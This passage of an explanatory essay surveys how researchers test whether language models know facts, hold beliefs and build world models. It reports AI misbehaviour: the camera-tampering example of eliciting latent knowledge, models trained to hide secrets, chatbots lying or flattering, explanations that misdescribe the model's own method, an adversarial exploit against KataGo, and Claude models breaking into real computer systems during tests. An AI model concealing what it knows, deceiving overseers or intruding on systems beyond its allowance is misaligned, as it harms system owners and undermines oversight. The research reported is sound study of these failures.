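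The lists also showed how often models make up facts about things that don't exist, which ordinary question sets tend not to reveal. Given the names of 100 such things, including the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout made up facts about 91. If a model describes imaginary straits as readily as real ones, its correct answers about the real ones are weaker evidence that it knows about them.

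### Five definitions and the tests they need

Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions of knowledge, each adapted from a philosopher, and worked out how one might test whether a model knows a proposition under each definition.

- True belief (Crispin Sartwell): p is true, and M believes p, every q that p implies, and no q that implies not-p. A test has to cover the consequences of p and anything that would conflict with it.
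- Justified true belief (Robert Nozick): p is true, M believes p, and M, or its inference to p, is partially interpretable. A test has to trace the belief to training text that states p or to reasoning that supports it.
- Basic knowledge (Timothy Williamson): M includes p in its "knowledge bank". A test would have to find a component that stores knowledge and nothing else, and Fierro and colleagues know of nobody who has found one.
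- Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski): p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates whatever causes M to believe p. A test might show that M distinguishes reliable from unreliable sources and relied on a reliable one.
- Prediction (J. L. Austin): M probably knows p in Sartwell's sense, and probably also knows, in that sense, each relevant q that believing p would lead it to believe. A test has to sample the situations in which p matters.

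Some of these definitions are loose adaptations. Nozick is best known for replacing justification with a different condition. Williamson thinks that nobody can know something false, yet the definition based on his work doesn't mention truth. If a model's "knowledge bank" is whatever it states, then a model that wrongly puts Koraku-en in Kyoto counts as knowing that the garden is there. Fierro and colleagues mention this reading but advise against it.

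One test of the definitions used a small model, Llama-3-8B, and the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model doesn't meet the true-belief definition. It meets the justification definition because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and the prediction definition because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

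It seems too harsh to say the model fails the true-belief condition. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't, and "mammals don't lay eggs" may be the same kind of generalisation. A tester would have to ask whether *any* mammals lay eggs to find a real contradiction. Testing a model on the consequences of p requires identifying those consequences correctly.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. Here "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

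| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models already knew things, and 54% thought they didn't. The computer scientists split 34% to 31%. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory: 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. (The survey dates from 2024, so opinions of existing models may have changed a good deal.)

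The philosophers preferred the intellectual virtue definition, which nobody yet knows how to test properly. They mostly rejected the prediction definition, which is closest to what researchers do. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the survey put some people off that definition.

### The same question in different words

An easy improvement on asking a question once is to ask it in several ways. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, collect 100 answers from a model across 20 wordings of a question. They then use statistical tests to find which answers stand out as the model's favourites, and assign the model one of five statuses:

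- consistent correct: one favourite, which is right
- conflicting correct: several favourites, one of which is right
- absent: no favourites, or mostly invalid answers
- conflicting wrong: several favourites, all wrong
- consistent wrong: one favourite, which is wrong

Suppose a multiple-choice question offers Okayama, Kyoto and Tokyo as the garden's location. A model picks Okayama for eight of ten wordings and Kyoto for the other two. It is very unlikely to be choosing evenly at random, since a split as improbable as this one would then come up only about 0.6% of the time. Okayama and Kyoto together clearly stand out from Tokyo. It remains to check whether the model really prefers Okayama to Kyoto. If it had no preference, the probability of eight or more Okayamas would be

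(45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 56 / 1024 ≈ 0.055

The cut-off is 0.05, so the model just misses "consistent correct" and gets "conflicting correct". With 80 right answers out of 100, that probability falls below one in a billion, and the same success rate counts as "consistent correct". Ten answers can also be too few to distinguish any pair of cities clearly from the third. If the two wrong answers had been one Kyoto and one Tokyo, the verdict would have been "absent" for this reason. Xiao and colleagues found that the verdicts stabilize at about 100 answers.

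A model with 80 right answers out of 100 might be right four times in five on every wording, or always right on 16 wordings and always wrong on four. Xiao and colleagues pool the answers, so both models get the same status, and collecting more answers wouldn't change that. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known only if the model is right more than half the time on *every* question about it. By that rule, the first model knows where the garden is and the second doesn't. The questions also go in both directions. To know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model has to be able to name the club when given the band, and the band when given the club.

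On an explanatory account, neither rule is decisive. A model that always fails on the same four wordings may still represent where the garden is, just as a local may know the garden but not recognise an old name for it. A model that errs at random may also represent it, if its developers have set it to pick words partly by chance. Consistent right answers don't prove knowledge either, since the giant table of conversations would give them too. But the five statuses do separate a model that is consistently wrong from one that has no idea, which an ordinary score doesn't. Only the consistently wrong model is a good candidate for misrepresenting something.

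### Changing one fact and checking the rest

Someone who knows a fact usually knows some of what follows from it. Fierro and colleagues describe tests in which researchers edit a model to change which team it gives for the footballer Lionel Messi, then ask it which league he plays in and which country he lives in. If the model works out these answers from a representation of where Messi plays, they should change when that representation changes.

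The edit makes this test more informative than asking about the team, the league and the country. An unedited model could get all three right because its training text stated each of them separately. In that case, changing the team would not change the model's answers about the league and the country.

A failure is harder to interpret. The edit may have overridden one answer without changing what the model represents. Or the model may lack a fact it needs to work out the consequence, such as which league Messi's new team plays in. Without that fact, it can't update his league, however well it represents the move. A player can also live across a border from his club, so his country of residence doesn't strictly follow from his team. A fair test would first check that the model has the other facts it needs.

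### Predicting what a model will do

If a model believes something, the belief should also affect its decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. They used 500 cases for each question, and in every case asked models for three probability judgements and 13 decisions. They tried to account for all 16 responses with one number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief.

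For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model answers yes, and a and b are constants for that decision, with b greater than 0. A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could in principle encode any pattern of behaviour, and finding one that fits would mean little.

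Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the instruction is to act if the probability is above a third. In another, the model can take a bet that wins two points if the claim is true and loses one if it is false. In a third, missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. A model that gives the claim a 40% probability should act in all three cases, and one that gives it 25% should decline in all three.

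For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from some responses and use it to predict the others. Given two cases in which a model responded differently, they could usually tell which response went with which case 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the problem was presented as a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

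This is the best evidence so far that attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour across many circumstances, as interpretationists require. But it is evidence of belief rather than knowledge, since a model with false beliefs could be just as predictable. The patient's data and the record of the game were also in the prompt, so the test mostly shows how consistently a model acts on what it has just read. It doesn't establish whether the model acts as consistently on facts stored in its weights.

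*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares what drives models' choices with the reasons the models give. In one version, a model chooses between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then names the attribute that mattered most. The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from the model's choices on 400 problems. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two drugs' ratings. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, a drug that is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety gets +1.5 for efficacy and −2 for safety. If nothing else differs, the model should choose the other drug, mainly because of safety.

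On 100 new problems, the weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the model named the attribute with the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. The mismatch rate fell to 11% when the top two contributions were far apart. In 314 mismatched cases, the researchers removed one of the two attributes and asked again. Removing the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

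These models were fairly small, and the reasons they gave were far from arbitrary. But the result is a problem for anyone who tests justification by asking a model to explain itself, as Fierro and colleagues did with the platypus, because a model can give a correct explanation that has little to do with why it answered as it did.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of five claims that almost nobody doubts, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Moon landings happened. Eight of the models were available in October 2025 and eight in February 2026. Each conversation contained 20 challenges and no evidence against the claim. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust, while others argued that a model can't check its sources and so can't be sure of anything. The researchers got every model to either drop a claim or suspend judgement.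 One model, asked to take a risk and be vulnerable, replied "The Earth is flat." The newer models held out longer and resisted the appeals to friendship better, but still gave in to the sceptical arguments.

These opinions seem unstable, but Sokol and colleagues use a strict standard. A model fails a challenge if it gives in on any of five runs, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgement. With twenty challenges and five runs, each model has 100 chances to give in on each claim. If it gave in 1% of the time, independently at each challenge, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The challenges in a conversation aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Sokol and colleagues also didn't test people, and a person might well agree that the Earth is flat just to end the conversation.

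Checking whether the model's other answers change too would be more informative. If a model concedes that the Earth is flat but then calculates flight times for a round one, it is still using a round Earth to work out other answers. In one conversation, GPT-4o went on to describe how ships and the sun would move on a flat Earth. A concession can therefore spread to related answers, though the model may only have been telling a story. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when it concedes.

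### Answers a model has but doesn't give

A model can also represent something that never appears in its answers. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes the best-known version of this problem, which the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published in December 2021. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, and use it to choose plans whose predicted results look good. One plan might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering, because the tampering affects the picture it has to predict. But the developers would approve the plan, because they can't see the tampering in the predicted picture. They need a way to train the model to report what it represents.

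An obvious way to get a model to report what it represents is to train it on questions whose answers people can check. But the model could also do well on these questions by predicting what people would conclude from what they can see. The two strategies give the same answers unless people are fooled, for example because someone has tampered with the cameras they rely on. Developers can include such cases in the training only if they can detect the tampering themselves.

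This kind of latent knowledge could pass the explanatory test. If the plan would disable the cameras, and the model represents this on good grounds and uses it to predict the picture correctly, the model knows about the tampering, even if it never reports it.

Experiments on existing models have mostly looked at simpler cases. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable? (2024)* gives the example of a model that answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state, while also giving the right answer, "Olympia", a high probability. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured such gaps systematically. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

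K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

With two ways of writing the right answer and three wrong answers, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer scores higher in five of them, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The researchers scored the answers in two ways, using the model's outputs and using a probe trained on its activations. Across about 1,700 questions and three small models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best K from the outputs, though the gap ranged from 14% to 57% depending on the model. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

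The researchers describe these as answers that the model knows perfectly. That seems too strong, because they supplied the right answer and the probe only had to recognise it. Many people who can't name the capital of Mongolia would pick out Ulaanbaatar from a list. The model may also be unable to use the information the probe reads, in which case it would fail the last question of the explanatory test.

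Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, a test that doesn't use probes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in the test. But without intermediate reasoning, the models couldn't reliably answer questions on 25% to 33% of the facts. When they reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

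Those recovered facts are better candidates for knowledge than the ones a probe detects, because the model retrieves them with no help except time to think. Facts that the model produces only after being given a hundred words of Wikipedia are harder to classify, because the passage doesn't contain the answer but helps much more than rewording the question would.

Researchers have also trained models to keep secrets, so that the researchers know what there is to find. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it, as in the party game Taboo. When the word was "smile", it showed up clearly in the activations of some later layers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also covers methods that need only text, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation,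 where it may be more likely to reveal the secret. A secret that researchers have planted may be easier to find than something a model learned to conceal during ordinary training.

### Lying, guessing and not knowing

When a model gives a false answer, it may be ignorant or dishonest. To tell which, researchers need to find out what it believes when it has no reason to mislead anyone, and compare this with what it says when it has one. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, a 2025 test of lying, relies on the assumption that models have beliefs which researchers can elicit, and their own results support this assumption for the most capable models.

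If a Kyoto tour company's chatbot normally says that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama, but says "Kyoto" once the company tells it to promote local sights, it is probably lying. If it says "Kyoto" with or without that instruction, it is probably mistaken. It might also believe that the garden is in Kyoto but say "Okayama" to please a user from there. It would then be both wrong and dishonest, but its answer would be scored as correct on a question set.

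This method fails if the model conceals its belief in both situations, as the models with secret words do. It would then look ignorant.

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably tell a grounded answer from a plausible invention. One of their proofs uses the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The study exists in one possible world but not in another. The model gets the same question in both worlds, so it gives each possible response with the same probability. Honesty requires it to answer correctly in the first world and decline in the second, each with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is less than 0.5, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no model can meet both requirements.

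The arithmetic is right, but the proof assumes that the model is the same in both worlds. If the study exists, people have probably written about it, and a model trained on what they wrote will have different weights. Grounding depends on this kind of difference. The proof applies only where training would have produced the same model either way, and in those cases the model doesn't know whether the study exists.

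Mason and Anand's other argument is harder to rebut. If it isn't practical for supervisors to check an answer, they will reward a true one and a convincing fabrication equally, so their feedback can't train the model to give true answers rather than fabricated ones.

They also asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers. The models tended to be more confident in the answers they had made up. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at picking out right answers, where 0.5 is guessing. A measure of how widely a model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens scored 0.76. These results need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models' stated probabilities are informative. Smolin and Wilder used those probabilities to predict what a model would do, not whether it was right, and a model can sincerely report high confidence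 in something it has made up.

### What none of the tests reach

The explanatory test has four questions, and each kind of evaluation helps with some of them:

| Kind of evaluation | Represents p? | Is p true? | Grounded? | Use explains success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets and lists of facts | Weak evidence | Checked | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rewordings | Some evidence | Checked | Not tested | Not tested |
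| Related facts after an edit | Good evidence | False by design | Not tested | Shows use, not success |
| Decisions and stated reasons | Some evidence | Not required | Not tested | Shows use, not success |
| Conversational pressure | Weak evidence | Chosen to be true | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hidden answers | Some evidence | Checked | Not tested | Only if the model can use them |
| Honesty tests | Some evidence | Checked | Not tested | Not tested |

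Researchers could fill some of these gaps by combining tests. For example, they could check that a model places Koraku-en in Okayama across many wordings of the question, edit the model to place the garden in Kyoto, and see whether it then starts directing travellers to Kyoto.

Grounding needs a different kind of test, in which the fact itself varies. The simplest way is to wait for a fact to change. If a museum moves to another city, a model trained on later text should give the new address, and an older model should give the previous one. This would show that the models' answers depend on the fact, at least through what people write. To find out whether a model relies on people who were in a position to know, researchers could train copies of a small model on texts about an invented garden. In some texts, a few people who say they have visited the garden would name one city, and a larger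 number repeating a rumour would name another. If the model always gave the rumoured city, its true answers about real gardens would seem to owe much more to luck.

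## Systems that succeed with a wrong picture of the world

A chatbot could book the right train to Koraku-en, a garden in Okayama, for every user in Osaka and still represent Okayama as a suburb of Osaka. The error would go unnoticed until a user asked whether they could walk there. Researchers have found several roughly similar systems, which do very well at their task but seem to have a wrong internal picture of the world.

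Researchers can easily mistake an unfamiliar picture of the world for a wrong one. Early linear probes of Othello-GPT, for example, did badly only because they were trained to classify pieces as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours". A picture is wrong only if it implies something false. To show that a picture is wrong, researchers can test the system in a situation where a right picture and a wrong one would lead it to act differently, or read the picture from its activations and compare it with the world.

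### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind language models) on routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models learned to predict the next direction. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

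One model learned from the shortest routes, one from nearly shortest routes, and one from random walks around the city. On new trips, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all the models' next turns were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

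Making legal moves is weak evidence that a system has an accurate picture of the world, though. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random needs no information about the board, but over 99% of its moves would be legal because the columns are rarely full.

So Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models accepted the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination ahead. Any continuation that is legal after one such route is legal after the other. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, the shortest-route model 0.10 and the nearly-shortest-route model 0.05.

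They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, using real streets wherever they could and adding false ones only where a route required them. The map had some streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional mistakes on top of a correct map could explain this, they took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, as often as the model made mistakes. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

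Detours did the most damage. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. The routes in its training set averaged about 40 steps, and the chance of at least one detour in 40 steps is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

A single detour seems to have been enough to make most routes invalid. The random-walk model did far better. Even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns at random, 74% of its routes were valid.

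### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. When tested at intersections left out of its training, a probe given the model's internal state and a legal move identified the next intersection in 89% of cases.

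They then tested whether the model used this map. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at one, they changed the model's activations to represent it at the other. If the model relied on its represented position, it should make the move that was right from the second intersection. In 200 cases, it did so 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8% of the time when they used the representations of random intersections.

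A model with such a good map can produce such a strange one because it has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a fairly small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. The correct intersection's representation is usually the strongest, but late in a long trip, when the destination is still far away, it weakens and another intersection's can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but is illegal where the taxi is.

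Trips like this were very rare in training. In only 0.1% of training steps had the model taken at least 60 moves while still being at least 20 moves from its destination, compared with 5.4% of steps in the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

So this model's errors are mostly about where the taxi is, and they are brief. The earlier check with mislabelled turns could not have revealed this, because it simulated a driver who knows where she is but occasionally writes down the wrong turn, and a driver who is wrong about her location makes different mistakes.

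Most of the model's errors are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so when the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually legal anyway. It then recovers its true position from its record of where it has just been. The model briefly succeeds with a false representation, which a test of its turns would not detect.

The original verdict still holds for the shortest-route model. Its position could be read this reliably at only 13% of intersections, though this is a much stricter standard than the earlier probe's average score. Changing its represented position had the right effect in more than half of trials at only 15% of intersections. The model did have an internal compass that pointed towards the destination and influenced its turns. A driver with a compass and a few fragments of a map can follow familiar routes, but will soon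 get lost after a wrong turn.

### Better training, better maps

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained the model to predict the next turn and also to predict its own next internal state from its current state and that turn. This encourages the model to keep everything it needs about the trip so far in its current state, instead of searching back through the list of turns.

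They trained models on the random walks and replaced three quarters of the turns with random detours. The model with the extra task produced valid routes 95% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. The map drawn from its routes still had some false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local. (The ordinary model had also improved on the original 74%, perhaps because it went through the training data six times instead of once.)

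Beckmann and colleagues found that the extra task improved the map. With the task, a probe could identify 95% of street connections, up from 82% in models of the same size without it, and the model lost its place about half as often. Some of the improvement in driving therefore came from using the map more reliably.

The routes a model is trained on seem to matter more than the task it is trained to do. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the shortest routes to train models to predict several turns ahead, and constrained their internal states to stay consistent. The best of them scored 0.14 on the test with two routes to the same place, compared with 0.11 for ordinary training. With 1% detours, its share of valid routes rose only from 69% to 73%. The original random-walk model, with ordinary training, had done much better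 on both tests.

The variety of its training routes is a more likely explanation for the random-walk model's success than the amount of training text. It had about 39 times as much text as the shortest-route model. But the model trained on nearly shortest routes had 14 times as much text as the shortest-route model and was just as large as the random-walk model, yet it did no better than the shortest-route model. Efficient routes don't show what drivers do after a wrong turn. In Othello, too, a model trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly through forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

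### Planets without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why, with a law for the force between two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

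The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output forces. If it already relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to work out the rest. But given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others badly. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a simple formula that fitted the model's predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so the distance between the planet and its sun had no effect.

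To check that their method could find the law, they repeated it with a simple program that had direct access to the true masses, velocities and positions. This time, the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

The experiment is good evidence that the model didn't use Newton's law when it learned the new task, but weaker evidence that it had a false picture of the planets. A system can predict an orbit without Newton's law by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing the curve. Such a system may not represent forces at all, and it need not represent anything falsely.

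Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found some evidence that models can work like this. They first identified a fault in how the original model represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the model had to learn which were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read a circular orbit from the model's representations of the bins, it came out as a fuzzy cloud. This fault is a better candidate for misrepresentation than the missing law, although Liu and colleagues read only the representations of single positions, which the model might have corrected later.

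Liu and colleagues then gave their own models exact coordinates, and added small errors to the past positions during training so that the models learned to recover from mistakes. What the models represented now depended on how much of the past they could see:

| Positions available | Variation in forces a probe could read | Variation in the ellipse a probe could read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
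| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With only two positions, a model can't fit an ellipse well, but it can estimate how the planet's motion is about to change. With 100, fitting an ellipse is the better method, and the models given that many predicted distant positions more accurately. Both kinds of model can be right, but giving the planet a sudden push could tell them apart. A model that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions should go wrong for a while, because the positions before and after the push lie on different ellipses. A model that works from the last two positions should recover almost at once.

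Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning partly destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to read the force from the model before fine-tuning it. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91. After fine-tuning, the model's own predictions correlated with the true force at 0.05. All the suns in the fine-tuning examples had the same mass, and during fine-tuning the model lost much of its information about the planets' speed and distance.

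Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to have information it lacked before. Internò and colleagues' models predicted a supernova simulation badly, and the probe recovered almost no information about energy from the original activations. A fully fine-tuned model seemed to do well, apparently because it had learned the answer during the test.

A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained, and the probe's readings were off by about a quarter on average. A linear probe of the raw positions also reached 0.45, so some of the information was easy to extract without the model. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the force to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues could reply that they were testing what the model relies on when it has to learn something new, and that unused information doesn't help with that. The results are compatible, since the model probably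 contained rough information about forces but didn't apply it as a law.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values were. The models mostly filled in the rest badly. Any of them could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the likeliest explanation is that they didn't recognise that it applied. (All three are from 2025, and newer models may do better.)

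### A blind spot in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have played better than the best humans since 2016, and KataGo, an open-source program, is one of the strongest.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Human amateurs can beat this attacker, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play.

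KataGo seems to misrepresent the ring as safe. Its estimate of its chances of winning usually stayed high until shortly before the capture, which suggests that it didn't expect to lose the ring, rather than that it saw the danger and judged another part of the board more important. One suggestion is that the network counts the empty points next to a chain of stones by passing information along the chain, and counts some of them twice when the chain closes into a loop. That would explain why the trick also works on other programs with similar networks. To confirm it, researchers would have to find this count inside the network and show that correcting it makes the program defend the ring.

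The blind spot lasted so long because ordinary games almost never exposed it. If such a ring decided one game in 10,000, losing all those games would affect 0.01% of a program's results. The programs had also learned mainly by playing against copies of themselves, which had the same blind spot and so never exploited it.

Repairs have helped only partly. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training on positions that contain rings, repeatedly training against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the same trick. These variations shouldn't have worked on a program that had learned the general fact that a surrounded ring can die, so the programs probably learned to recognise the examples they had seen.

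### Adding one way and describing another

The Anthropic study that found the hidden step through "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at once. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other works out exactly that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had worked this out, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but they had found a different one inside the model.

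The model's picture of the numbers isn't wrong here. Its method is unfamiliar, but it works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true answer. (An estimate of 88 would have produced 85.) The part that works out the last digit is also more than a memorised answer to one sum, because the researchers found it active in quite different texts, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number.

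The model's mistake is about how it did the sum, and even this may not be misrepresentation. To misrepresent its method, the model would need an internal state that represents that method. It may have none, and may have answered "How did you do that?" by repeating how people explain addition. Researchers could test this by disabling the route that gives the last digit and asking again. If the answers went wrong but the explanation stayed exactly the same, the explanation was probably never a report of how the model did the sum.

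People are sometimes wrong about their own methods too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that models differ from people in using several different mechanisms in parallel. If so, explanations that models learn from human text will often misdescribe how the models work. An explanation is more trustworthy if the model writes it out before answering, because the model may then actually use the carrying step it describes.

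### Real systems in a supposed simulation

The earlier examples came from planned experiments, but in 2026 models misjudged their situation by accident. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests of their cybersecurity skills. In each test, the model had to retrieve information hidden on another machine as part of a fictional exercise. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that the model had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

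In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. When the model couldn't reach its target, it found the real site and broke into that instead. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents, all in tests from the same company. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

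The models' technical skills worked on the real systems as they would have in the exercise, so in that respect the models succeeded. But they may have wrongly represented the situation as a simulation. They had a good reason to, since their instructions said it was one. A realistic website was only weak evidence against this, because tests of this kind often include realistic details.

But they could also have been reckless without any false belief. Suppose a model initially puts the chance that the systems are real at 1 in 1,000, and then sees evidence that is 50 times as likely if they are real as if they are simulated. The odds rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. The model would still be right to think it was probably in a simulation, but it should stop, because a 5% chance of breaking into a stranger's computer is far too high.

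A third possibility is that the models barely represented the question and just continued with the task. Anthropic wrote in its July report that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise, which is compatible with all three explanations. The September finding counts somewhat against the third, since a system has to register evidence to discount it. Transcripts can show that a model mentioned a clue and continued anyway, but its written reasons may not be what drove its choice, as in Freedman and Toni's experiment with the two drugs.

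Anthropic could learn more by rerunning the exercises on machines safely cut off from the internet, keeping the instructions the same but varying how strong the signs are that the systems are real. If a probe could read "real" or "simulated" from the model's activations, it might show whether the model's representation changes as the signs get stronger. If it changes and the model carries on anyway, the problem is how the model uses what it represents. That would need a different repair from a failure to take in the evidence, which is the problem if the representation doesn't change.

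### What failure under changed conditions shows

| Case | What seems to be misrepresented | Does success survive changed conditions? | How researchers found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi model, shortest routes | Most of the street map, if it has one | No, one detour is often fatal | By behaviour, then confirmed inside |
| Taxi model, random walks | The taxi's position, briefly | Mostly, except far into long trips | By behaviour, then correctly explained by looking inside |
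| Orbit model | Perhaps space; the law of force may just be missing | Not when it has to learn forces | By behaviour after fine-tuning; probes gave a more favourable picture |
| Go programs | Whether a surrounding ring is safe | Yes, until an opponent aims at the flaw | By behaviour |
| Addition | At most, the model's own method | The last-digit step does | By looking inside and comparing with its explanation |
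| Simulation incidents | Perhaps whether the systems were real | The skills worked, but the actions became harmful | By behaviour |

Yetman argues that representations are useful in explaining behaviour largely because they account for its robustness, which means that the behaviour doesn't depend on small details of the situation. A squirrel that represents where a bird feeder is can reach it along a new branch, while one that had only memorised a sequence of jumps would be stuck if someone moved the branch. So if a system fails after a small change in conditions, that is some evidence that it had only a memorised sequence.

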